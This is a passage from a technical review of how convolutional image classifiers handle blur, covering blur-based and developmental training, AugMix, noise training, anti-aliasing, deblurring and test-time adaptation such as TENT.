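These findings are compatible with the transfer between kinds of blur in VGG-16, because Geirhos and colleagues included only one kind. Defocus, camera shake and Gaussian blur all remove fine detail, so a network that learns to classify images without it is partly prepared for all three. Noise and rotation pose different problems. The designs also differ. The VGG-16 study fine-tuned an already trained network with 1,000 classes, while Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch with 16.

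Training on one distortion may not help with another, though, even if the two look similar. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and people find the two much alike. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Even when networks were trained on eight kinds of image, leaving out one of the two noises, they scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

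Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, dispute the pessimistic conclusion directly. They trained eight convolutional networks from scratch on greyscale ImageNet pictures, in three versions:

- The standard version used only clear images.
- The weak-blur version used 69.4% clear images, 21.3% with σ = 1, and small shares with σ from 2 to 5. These proportions came from eye-tracking data on people walking, ordering coffee and making sandwiches, and approximate how blurred the next thing a person looks at tends to be.
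- The strong-blur version used σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 equally often.

Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 corruptions tested, which were the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and the four extra ones. The strong-blur networks did much better on all five blurs and all four kinds of pixel noise, and better on JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic distortion. Strong blur training did not help with weather, reduced contrast, saturation or spatter. The gains broadly match the overlap between blur, noise, pixelation and compression that Laugros and colleagues measured.

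In the 2018 study, blur training helped with low contrast but not noise, whereas in the 2024 study it helped with noise but not low contrast. The difference on noise may depend on how strong the noise was. Geirhos and colleagues added strong noise to images whose contrast they had already cut to 30%. The ordinary network performed at chance on these images, so a modest gain in robustness would not have shown. ImageNet-C also includes mild noise. The difference on contrast has no equally simple explanation. Blur training clearly prepares a network for other blurs, but its effect on other distortions depends on the details of the training and the test.

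### Blurred images first, sharp images later

Other studies test whether the order of the training images matters. Newborns see poorly, and their sight sharpens over months. Children whose congenital cataracts are removed late start with fairly sharp vision, and they later have difficulty judging faces as a whole. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning faces. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed instead that starting with blur teaches the brain to combine information over larger areas, and that these children skipped this stage.

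Pawan Sinha and his colleagues trained a network to recognise faces from sharp images, blurred images, or one kind followed by the other. Starting with blurred faces produced first-layer filters that covered larger areas, and the filters stayed large when sharp faces followed. Training on blurred and then sharp faces also gave the best overall accuracy across levels of blur. In the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), Sinha, the senior investigator, suggested that training on degraded images first might improve image recognition in general. He also warned against treating such networks as stand-ins for human vision.

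Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, replicated the result but rejected the conclusion. The blurry-first network did better only on average across blur levels, and on sharp faces it did worse than a network trained on sharp faces alone. They also trained a network on sharp and blurred faces (σ = 4) in random order, and it outperformed the blurry-first network at every level of blur. In their view, the original experiment showed only that a network tested on blurred and sharp images benefits from training on both.

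They then compared a network trained for 500 epochs on the mixture with one trained for 250 epochs on blurred faces alone, then 500 on the mixture. The extra blurred stage made the network worse, despite the longer training. Features from sharp-only training also transferred better to unfamiliar faces and indoor scenes than features from the blurry-first schedule, even though the blurry-first filters covered larger areas. These experiments used few repetitions, but the results were consistent.

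For objects, training on blurred images before clear ones usually fails even to preserve robustness to blur. *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence* reports that networks trained on blurred and then clear faces could still recognise blurred faces, whereas networks trained on the same sequence with objects lost the ability to recognise blurred objects. The face network also kept a preference for low frequencies. In their 2024 paper, Jang and Tong attribute the loss for objects to forgetting, because the network switches to using fine detail when training on clear images, where it gives higher accuracy.

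Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) recorded this forgetting during training in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*. They trained MobileNet, a compact network, on 1,000 ImageNet classes in five stages, starting with images that had lost most detail finer than about 37 pixels. Accuracy on the coarsest images fell to 0% as soon as the second stage introduced finer detail. A second network, trained with some of the earlier images kept in each later stage, finished with 32% accuracy on the coarsest images, compared with 0% for standard training.

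That network's robustness came with a drop in accuracy on unfiltered images from 60% to 51%, far more than the 0.29-point drop in VGG-16. Its training used much stronger blur and included unfiltered images only in the last stage, where they made up half of the set. VGG-16 was fully trained on sharp images before it was trained on blurred ones.

Yoshihara and colleagues also tried a schedule that reduced σ from 4 to 0 and ended with 20 epochs of sharp images. Networks trained this way were barely more robust to blur than those trained only on sharp images, while networks trained on the random mixture came close to human accuracy across a wide range of blur. Changing the learning rate and the length of training did not produce a significantly better schedule.

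Early blur may still help a network learn categories. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) found that gradually reducing blur during training improved recognition of everyday categories, but only with greyscale images.

Three papers from 2025 study training that moves from blurred to sharp images. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* extends a gradual schedule of this kind from faces to general image recognition. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* applies schedules of blur, colour and smooth motion to networks that learn from unlabelled videos, and reports that each schedule alone and all three combined improved robustness to corruptions. The absence of labels may matter, since forgetting in the earlier studies occurred in networks trained to maximise accuracy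 on labelled sharp images. *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* describes the advantages of moving from blurred to clear images as incomplete. For a classifier trained on labelled photographs, the evidence still favours mixing sharp and blurred images until the end of training.

### Resemblance to human vision

Jang and Tong asked whether the lack of blur in training explains some of the differences between networks and human vision. They checked whether images that produced similar responses in a network also produced similar responses in the brains of ten people. Blur-trained networks matched the brain better overall, both in early visual areas and in areas that respond to objects.

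A network can match the brain more closely without recognising images better. Standard networks distinguished high-pass images well, whereas early visual areas in people responded to different high-pass images in much the same way. Blur-trained networks matched these areas better because they distinguished the images less well. In monkeys, blur training improved predictions of single-neuron recordings from the first two visual areas but not from V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, later areas that are more closely involved in recognising objects.

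Training on strong blur also made networks rely more on shape. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, these networks chose the shape more than 60% of the time, still well below the human rate. Training on weak blur had only a small effect. Yoshihara and colleagues also found a small shift towards shape when they blurred half of the images with σ = 4, and almost none with 1,000 classes. The amount of blur probably explains much of the difference between the studies, because the strong-blur set went up to σ = 8 and left only a fifth of the images clear.

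Other tests suggest that a network trained on blurred images can respond to coarser patterns without using the overall arrangement of an object, as people do. Yoshihara and colleagues covered alternate tiles of each picture with grey, which hides local detail but leaves the general layout visible. People lose little accuracy on such pictures, but blur training did not help AlexNet with them.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the strongest reliance on shape of any model so far, along with better recognition of abstract shapes and greater resistance to corruptions. Its training schedule imitates how acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop in humans, so blur may account for only part of the improvement.

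## Training for blur without knowing the blur in advance

Training on blurred images works best for the blurs in the training set and similar ones. A designer who cannot predict the blur can instead try to make the network less dependent on fine detail in general. Researchers have tried to do this by altering the training images in other ways, changing the network's architecture and changing the loss function.

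### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced a method that trains on random mixtures of altered copies of each image:

1. Pick one to three operations at random, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of brightness levels, and apply them in turn to the original image. Do this three times to get three altered copies.
2. Average the three copies pixel by pixel, using random weights that sum to one.
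3. Average the result with the original image, using another random weight.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second mixture of the same image.

In symbols, each mixture is

x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·[w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x)],

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the three chains of operations, w₁ to w₃ their weights and m the weight of the original. A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Averaging several short chains gives variety while keeping the result close to the original.

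The network then makes predictions for the original and both mixtures, and training minimises

L(p, y) + λ·JS(p; p₁; p₂).

Here L is the usual loss on the original image, p, p₁ and p₂ are the three sets of predicted probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the predictions disagree:

JS = ⅓ [KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)],

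where M is the average of the three predictions and KL(p‖M) = Σ p log(p/M), summed over classes. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and the first mixture but 0.3 on the second, with "teapot" as the only other class. The average for "cat" is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.19. If all three predictions agreed, the penalty would be zero. The label enters only through the original image, so the mixtures just have to produce the same answer as the original.

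Hendrycks and colleagues measured each part's contribution on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 26.9%. Applying one random chain to each image reduced it to 17.0%, mixing several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the variety of the training images.

AugMix takes its operations from an earlier method, AutoAugment, but leaves out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square) because these might overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions. It also uses no noise or blur. Leaving out sharpness matters here because the usual software version of that operation can soften an image as well as sharpen it. It also means that AugMix does not directly train a network on over-sharpened images, and ImageNet-C has no sharpening corruption to reveal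 a weakness there.

The table gives corruption errors for ResNet-50, where 100% means as many errors as AlexNet. "Restricted" means without the operations that AugMix leaves out.

| Training | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 90% | 84% | 80% | 80.6% |
| AutoAugment, restricted | 77% | 83% | 80% | 81% | 72.7% |
| AugMix | 70% | 80% | 66% | 66% | 68.4% |
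| AugMix and Stylized-ImageNet | 69% | 77% | 63% | 72% | 64.9% |

AugMix improved results on all four types of blur, most of all motion and zoom blur, and lowered the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding Stylized-ImageNet improved the overall score but worsened results on zoom blur.

AugMix also reduced the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 23.0% to 8.5%, averaged over four architectures. These figures cover all 15 corruptions, so they support using confidence thresholds on degraded images in general more than on blurred images in particular.

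### AutoAugment, DeepAugment and PixMix

AutoAugment searches for the combinations of operations that give the best clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on nearly all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, even though it was not designed for robustness. However, its full set of operations includes blurring and contrast changes. The restricted version in the table lowered the corruption error by 4 to 7 points on three of the blurs and raised it by a point on zoom blur, so the search itself does not seem to protect much against unseen blur.

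As Saikia and colleagues describe it, DeepAugment distorts each training image by passing it through a network with randomly altered weights, originally built to compress images or increase their resolution. The results include distortions that no short list of operations would produce. On the ImageNet-C blurs, combining DeepAugment with AugMix gives almost the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that the classifier learns different things from each. But the altered network can easily soften its output, so some DeepAugment images may amount to blurred ones.

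PixMix, a later method by Hendrycks and others, mixes training images with fractals and other intricate patterns rather than with altered copies of the same images. Because this adds false detail while blur removes real detail, a good average score is weak evidence that PixMix handles blur well, unless its error rates on the individual blurs are also low.

### Training with noise

Random noise also adds false detail, yet Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that it can help with blur if it is strong enough. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and added Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. The best results came from noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They compared it with several other methods (accuracy, averaged over severities):

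| Network | Clean | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39% | 27% | 39% | 36% |
| Strong noise (0.5) | 75.9% | 47% | 38% | 43% | 42% |
| Mixed weaker noise (0.08 to 0.38) | 76.1% | 43% | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 47% | 37% | 43% | 40% |
| Learned noise with local patterns, and Stylized-ImageNet | 74.1% | 41% | 39% | 46% | 37% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48% | 35% | 54% | 49% |
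| Anti-aliased | 77.0% | 40% | 29% | 38% | 39% |

Strong noise raised accuracy by 8 points under defocus and 6 under zoom blur, while the weaker mixture raised it by 4 and 1. A likely reason is that weak noise masks only the finest detail, which is faint in photographs. Strong noise also masks coarser detail, so the network has to learn from the broad shapes that remain.

The strength of the noise may also explain why Yin and colleagues found little or no gain on defocus and zoom blur. They drew the noise level at random between 0 and 0.4, so much of their noise was weak. (Their accuracies are not directly comparable with these. Rusak and colleagues tested on JPEG-compressed copies of the corrupted images, and compression can lower scores.)

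Rusak and colleagues then replaced the fixed noise with noise that a second network learns to generate. The two networks have opposite aims:

min over θ, max over φ, of the average of L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where θ and φ are the weights of the classifier f and the noise generator, δ is a noise sample and its overall size is fixed. The generator looks for the type of noise that causes the most errors, and the classifier learns to withstand it. Adversarial training instead chooses a separate perturbation for every image. Here the noise does not depend on the image, and in the basic version each pixel gets its own independent value. The classifier also trains on noise from earlier versions of the generator so that it doesn't forget them.

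The median size of noise needed to cause an error on the ordinary network was 16.2 for the learned noise and 39.0 for Gaussian noise. Training on the learned noise improved accuracy on noisy images but gave no advantage over plain strong noise on any of the blurs. Another version, whose generator could make small local patterns, gave the best average on ImageNet-C when combined with Stylized-ImageNet (52.6%, compared with 48.3% for AugMix). AugMix did better on the four blurs alone, averaging 46.5% compared with 41%, so someone worried about blur would choose the wrong method if they relied on the overall average.

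### Anti-aliased networks

Convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their internal maps of the image, often by keeping only every second value. This can turn a pattern that is too fine for the smaller grid into a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur slightly before discarding values. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) applies this remedy as a small change to existing networks.

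Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, shows the problem. With windows of two values, the repeating signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves by one position, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so a tiny shift of the image can substantially change the result.

Zhang splits the operation into separate steps. The network first takes the maximum at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. It then averages neighbours with the weights 1, 2, 1 (divided by 4) before discarding every second value. The result is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one, so the two differ much less than they would without the averaging. The weights are fixed, so the network has nothing extra to learn. The same averaging step works for convolutions that skip positions.

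The table gives ResNet-50's error rates on ImageNet-C with two of the filters. The wider filter, with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, is roughly a Gaussian blur with σ = 1, measured in grid steps of the layer that uses it.

| Filter | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 73.4% | 61.4% | 63.9% |
| 1, 2, 1 | 58.4% | 71.7% | 60.7% | 61.6% |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 60.3% | 71.4% | 61.6% | 61.3% |

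The filters lowered the error by 1 to 3 points on defocus blur and by 2 to 3 points on zoom blur, but hardly changed it on motion blur. Clean accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which accounts for part of these small gains. The error on Gaussian noise fell more, by up to 5 points. This pattern makes sense because a blurred image has much less fine detail to cause aliasing than a noisy one.

A comparison in the AugMix experiments overstates how much anti-aliasing helps with defocus blur. The anti-aliased network has a corruption error of 74% on defocus, compared with 82% for the ordinary network, but Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded the anti-aliased network ready-trained and trained the ordinary one themselves. Rusak and colleagues list 75% for a downloaded ordinary ResNet-50, so nearly all of the 8-point gap comes from differences in training.

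Saikia and colleagues found another way to smooth what happens inside a network. During training they penalise differences between neighbouring values in the output F of the first layer:

Σ |F(i, j+1) − F(i, j)| + |F(i+1, j) − F(i, j)|, summed over all positions.

Saikia and colleagues penalise filters that respond erratically to fine texture during training. With 100 ImageNet classes, adding this penalty to AugMix lowered the average error over all corruptions from 40.9% to 35.9%. It reduced error on every corruption they class as affecting high frequencies, including blur, but error on clean images rose from 11.8% to 14.8%, and results on fog, brightness and contrast got worse. To recover that accuracy, they combined the network with a second one trained on altered contrast. In the combined system, the first network also trains on Gaussian blur, so that system's defocus results no longer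 measure performance on unseen blur.

### Looking for features that stay reliable

Another approach changes the training objective but keeps the images and the architecture. It assumes that the training data come from several environments, for example a set of sharp photographs and a set of blurred ones. Fur helps identify a cat only in the sharp set, while the outline helps in both. A method that favours cues that work in every environment should therefore favour the outline.

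Group-robust training minimises the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Suppose 90% of the training images are sharp and the rest are blurred. Network A misclassifies 10% of sharp images and 30% of blurred ones, an average of 12%. Network B misclassifies 14% and 16%, an average of 14.2%. A has the lower average error, but B is better by the worst-group criterion because its highest group error is 16%, compared with 30% for A.

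Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version minimises

Σ [R_e(f) + λ·(dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²], summed over environments e,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e, f the network's output and w a number that scales it. If making the network more or less confident would reduce the loss in one environment, the derivative is not zero and the network pays a penalty. Fur would incur one, because a network that relies on it should be confident on sharp images and cautious on blurred ones.

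These objectives showed little advantage over ordinary training in controlled comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed in 2020 because earlier papers had used different architectures, datasets and tuning procedures. When they tested every method under the same conditions, none beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than a percentage point on average. The environments in DomainBed differ in things like artistic style, rotation or the location of a wildlife camera, so this is only indirect evidence about blur.

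There are also reasons to expect these objectives to help little with unseen blur. They need environments that differ in blur, so someone has to supply blurred images first, and the blur in the worst training group may be much milder than the blur in use. Software can also produce sharp and altered versions of the same picture, which are more informative than separate collections of sharp and blurred pictures. AugMix's consistency loss uses such pairs directly.

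### The resemblance objection

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie raise the main objection to training on altered images. Their networks trained on overlaid shifted copies, described earlier, did well on motion blur without training on it. AugMix also overlays shifted copies. Gains from such methods may therefore come from training images that resemble the test corruptions, rather than from a general ability to handle damaged images.

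To measure resemblance, they use a network trained on ordinary images. For any alteration t, they record the average change f(t) that it causes in the network's last hidden layer. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

where a runs over a large sample of the alterations that the method produces and c over examples of the corruption. The minimum is important because a method can prepare a network for a corruption even if only a few of its images resemble it. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

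They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks did better on corruptions that resembled their training images. Including horizontal shifts brought the training images much closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise. Training images with patches of noise were close to those with glass blur, which swaps neighbouring pixels.

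Next, Mintun and colleagues built a test set of unfamiliar corruptions. They designed 30, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted them to be about equally hard for an ordinary network. The last column of the table gives the improvement over ordinary training when tested on the new set, as a share of the improvement on ImageNet-C.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new set | Share of gain kept |
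|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
| Learned noise with local patterns | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| Patches of noise | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

The DeepAugment and learned-noise networks had already been trained with different settings, so their shares are approximate. Five robust networks that do not depend mainly on altered images, including a vision transformer and a network pretrained on a very large collection, showed no consistent drop on the new set. This supports the idea that resemblance inflates the other methods' scores.

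This evidence is less damaging for blur than it looks, because none of the ten new ImageNet corruptions is an ordinary blur. The losses show that the methods transfer poorly to corruptions such as sparkles and wave patterns. The matching set for CIFAR-10 does include a circular motion blur, on which AugMix halved the error from 11.8% to 5.9%, and colour fringes like those of a real lens, on which it reduced the error from 42.9% to 19.2%. Training with patches of noise increased both errors, to 59.5% in the case of colour fringes.

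The circular blur also illustrates the objection, since AugMix overlays rotated copies of an image and the result looks like circular blur. But this resemblance is an advantage for someone building a classifier. Mintun and colleagues stress that networks do generalise among similar alterations, and that adding many dissimilar ones does little harm. A varied set of simple operations may therefore cover many blurs that nobody listed. However, a good score on disk-shaped or straight-line blur does not prove robustness to every kind. For example, AugMix and DeepAugment improved results much less on real blurry photographs than on simulated blur.

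Resemblance between training and test images does not seem to explain every gain. To a person, an image with strong pixel noise looks nothing like a defocused one, yet training on noise raised accuracy under defocus by 8 points. The penalty on uneven first-layer outputs uses no altered images. These methods probably work by making fine detail less useful to the network, though they have so far helped less than AugMix on motion and zoom blur.

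Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning on one set of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar set. The extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the test corruptions to be used for tuning.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Altering the training images is still a dominant direction in research on corruptions, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Some recent work has adopted the stricter test. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) evaluates its method on both the original corruptions and the dissimilar ones, and excludes from training any noise type that appears in either test set. However, its main scores are averages over all corruptions in a set, which can improve without any improvement on blur.

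Other recent designs test on blur that is only partly unseen. *BIRD* (2025) transfers robustness from a teacher network to a student and holds out Gaussian blur for the final test, but its teachers train on defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur. Gaussian blur is so similar to defocus blur that success on it would be closer to a result on known blur than on unseen blur.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) adds noise inside the network, shaped to match the changes that altered images cause there, and reports that this improves robustness. Its tests included motion blur. The images were pictures of clothing only 28 pixels wide, and Gaussian blur affected the networks so little that the researchers dropped it from the study. Gaussian blur can be a serious problem in photographs, so results on these small images are a weak guide to them.

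There is little reason to exclude blur from training when the classifier is meant for a product rather than a benchmark. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), a network trained only on clean images scored about 20% under Gaussian blur with σ = 2. Blurring 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to more than 80%, but blurring larger shares lowered accuracy on clean images. A designer who expects blur of an unknown kind can therefore combine a method such as AugMix with a small share of images blurred by many kernels, and hold some kinds of blur out of training to test the result.

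## Correcting the image or the model at test time

Retraining a classifier on blurred or altered images requires the training data, the labels and time. Someone who has only the finished classifier can still deblur each image before classifying it, adjust the classifier to the images it receives, or take a better photograph.

### Deblurring before classification

Deblurring methods first estimate the blur kernel, then use deconvolution to look for a sharp image that would produce the blurred one when convolved with that kernel. Many sharp images fit almost equally well, so deconvolution methods usually favour ones that resemble ordinary photographs.

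Vasiljevic and colleagues tested the best case by giving a deconvolution method the true blur kernel, a disk of radius 8, and passing the deblurred images to the original VGG-16. On ten images from each class, top-five accuracy rose from 61.57% to 87.00%, compared with 90.60% on the sharp originals. On the same blurred images without deblurring, the network fine-tuned on several radii scored 87.15%, and the network fine-tuned only on radius 8 scored 88.3%.

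Deblurring did only narrowly worse than fine-tuning. It scored 0.15 percentage points below the first fine-tuned network, a difference of 15 images out of 10,000. It scored 1.3 points below the second, which is a fairer comparison because both methods relied on knowing the kernel. However, the second network was almost useless on sharp images, while deblurring leaves the classifier unchanged. The bigger disadvantage of deblurring was time, as deconvolution took about four minutes per image on a graphics processor, or about 28 days for the whole test.

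A wrong kernel can also do harm. Suppose a lens has blurred an image with a Gaussian of σ = 1, but someone assumes σ = 1.5 and divides by that kernel's transfer function. A pattern that repeats every four pixels comes out with 4.7 times its true contrast, far more than ordinary sharpening would give it. Practical methods limit this amplification, but they still depend on a good estimate of the kernel.

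Nguyen, Soloviev and colleagues (2021), in *Nonuniform Defocus Removal for Image Classification*, studied a flat object that a camera views at an angle, so that only one strip of it is in focus. This could happen when a factory moves a fault-detection system to a production line with a different camera position. They model the photograph as

i = Σ (μₙ ⊙ o) ∗ pₙ + noise, summed over strips n,

where o is the sharp image, μₙ a mask that selects strip n, pₙ the kernel for that strip and ∗ convolution. Their algorithm blurs its current guess at o in this way, compares the result with the photograph, and changes the guess to reduce the squared difference. It also keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range. For the classification test, they repeated this 20 times per image.

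In one experiment, a small network scored 70.09% on undistorted CIFAR-10 images. Simulated defocus reduced its accuracy to 50.67%, and deblurring the images raised it to 65.35% without retraining, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Under stronger defocus, accuracy fell to 42.24%, and deblurring raised it to 56.46%, recovering about half the loss.

These conditions were also favourable, because the algorithm knew the camera's angle and the amount of blur, and it was given a margin around each picture containing the light that the blur had spread past the edges. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare deblurring with fine-tuning, so their result does not contradict the earlier one. Both studies show that deblurring works well when the blur is known, but neither tested its effect on classification when the blur must be estimated from the image.

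### Why a better-looking image can be no easier to classify

Deblurring cannot raise the best accuracy that any classifier could reach on blurred images, because the deblurred image is computed entirely from the blurred one and contains no new information about the label. It can help a given classifier only by making the image more like its training images, which is a different goal from making the image look better to people.

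Many restoration networks are trained to minimise the squared error of each pixel. Suppose blur has erased some stripes, and a pixel was equally likely to have been 50 or 150. Predicting 100 always gives a squared error of 2,500, while predicting 150 gives either 0 or 10,000, an average of 5,000. The network therefore minimises its expected error by filling the area with flat grey. The result may look clean, but it lacks the texture that the classifier relies on.

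Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, can fill in detail instead of averaging it away. This makes the restored image look sharper, but the new detail is only a plausible guess. For example, the model might add fur to a blurred teapot, which would give the classifier evidence for the wrong class.

One remedy is to train the enhancement for the classifier. Sharma, Diba and colleagues (2017), in *Classification Driven Dynamic Image Enhancement*, built a network that looks at each image and produces a filter for it. The filtered image then goes to a classifier, and the two networks train together on the loss

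MSE(T, Y′) + L(P, y).

The first term of the training loss is the squared difference between the filtered brightness Y′ and a target T produced by a standard enhancement method such as sharpening. The second is the usual classification loss for predictions P and label y. Because the second term also affects the filter, training favours enhancements that help the classifier. A larger version combines five enhancements with the original image, in case some of them make the image worse.

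Sharma and colleagues report higher accuracy on pictures of birds, everyday objects, indoor scenes and textures. They started from clean photographs and retrained part of the classifier, so the experiment does not measure recovery from blur. The same loss could be used to train a deblurring network on blurred inputs and sharp targets, but this would again require labels and examples of the expected blur.

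### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation adjusts the classifier to unlabelled images as they arrive. The simplest form changes only the batch-normalisation layers, which many convolutional networks use to keep their internal signals in a standard range. For each channel, such a layer computes

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. (This σ has nothing to do with the width of a blur kernel.) After training, the network normally keeps using the μ and σ of its training images.

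Blur makes the stored mean and standard deviation wrong. For example, a channel that responds to fine edges might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on sharp images. Blur weakens the responses, so the mean might fall to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 0.4. A response of 1.2 is then strong for a blurred image, but normalising it with the sharp-image values gives −0.8, which is below average. Normalising with the blurred-image values gives +1, so later layers again receive a signal that an edge is present.

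*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, by Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, blends the old and new statistics:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μ_train + n/(N + n) · μ_test,

with the same formula for the variance. Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how many images the training statistics count for. With N = 16 and eight test images, the training statistics get two-thirds of the weight. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C. The last column uses at least 4,096 images of the same corruption and severity, and no training statistics.

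| Network (ResNet-50) | No adaptation | 8 images | 4,096 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2% | 48.6% | 50.7% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
| DeepAugment | 52.6% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1% | 62.2% | 64.5% |

Adaptation improved even the networks that had trained on altered images, so the two approaches work well together. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, found similar results when adapting with 32 images, which raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%. All these figures are averages over 15 corruptions, so the gain on blur alone could be larger or smaller.

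The result also helps to explain why classifiers fail. Correcting means and variances could not have restored so much accuracy if the network relied only on features that the corruption had destroyed, so some useful features must still be present, but at the wrong scale for the later layers.

Schneider and colleagues also used the statistics to estimate accuracy without labels. For one channel, their squared distance between training and test statistics is

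((μ_train − μ_test)/σ_train)² + (1 − σ_test/σ_train)²,

which is 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8 for the edge channel above. Averaged over the network, a larger distance went with a higher error rate. A line fitted to one corruption predicted accuracy on it to within about 1 or 2 points. A line fitted to a different corruption of the same category, such as Gaussian blur for the other blurs, was off by about 5 to 15 points. The distance can therefore show that something has changed, but it gives only a rough estimate of accuracy under an unfamiliar blur.

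### TENT

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go one step further and also adjust γ and β. They have no labels, so they minimise the entropy of the predictions,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over classes c.

With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Minimising H therefore makes the network more confident. The idea is that confident predictions are more often correct, so adjustments that increase confidence across a whole batch should also tend to improve accuracy. For each batch, the method:

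1. computes μ and σ in every normalisation layer from the batch itself;
2. classifies the images;
3. changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy, which affects the next batch.

All other weights stay fixed, and γ and β make up less than 1% of the total.

With batches of 64 images, a ResNet-50 adapted in this way had an error rate of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with about 61% without adaptation. Recomputing μ and σ alone reduced the error to 49.9%, which is nearly two-thirds of the improvement. For every type of corruption except noise, including all four blurs, Wang and colleagues also report lower error than that of the network Rusak and colleagues trained on learned noise. Error on the original images did not rise.

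Adapting a network to make more confident predictions does not always make it more accurate. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. If most of the initial predictions are wrong, adaptation can make the network more confident in its mistakes. Adaptation also makes high entropy a less reliable sign of blur.

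### Where adaptation breaks down

The tests above used favourable conditions, with many images at a time, a single corruption and a random mix of classes. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptation can fail to help, or even do harm, when any of these conditions is missing.

A small batch gives poor estimates of the mean and variance. When Schneider and colleagues ignored the training statistics, they needed about eight images to beat the unadapted network. Blending in those statistics let even a single image lower the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 71.4%. In *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024), methods that rely on normalisation statistics without such a safeguard fell almost to random guessing on satellite images at the smallest batch sizes.

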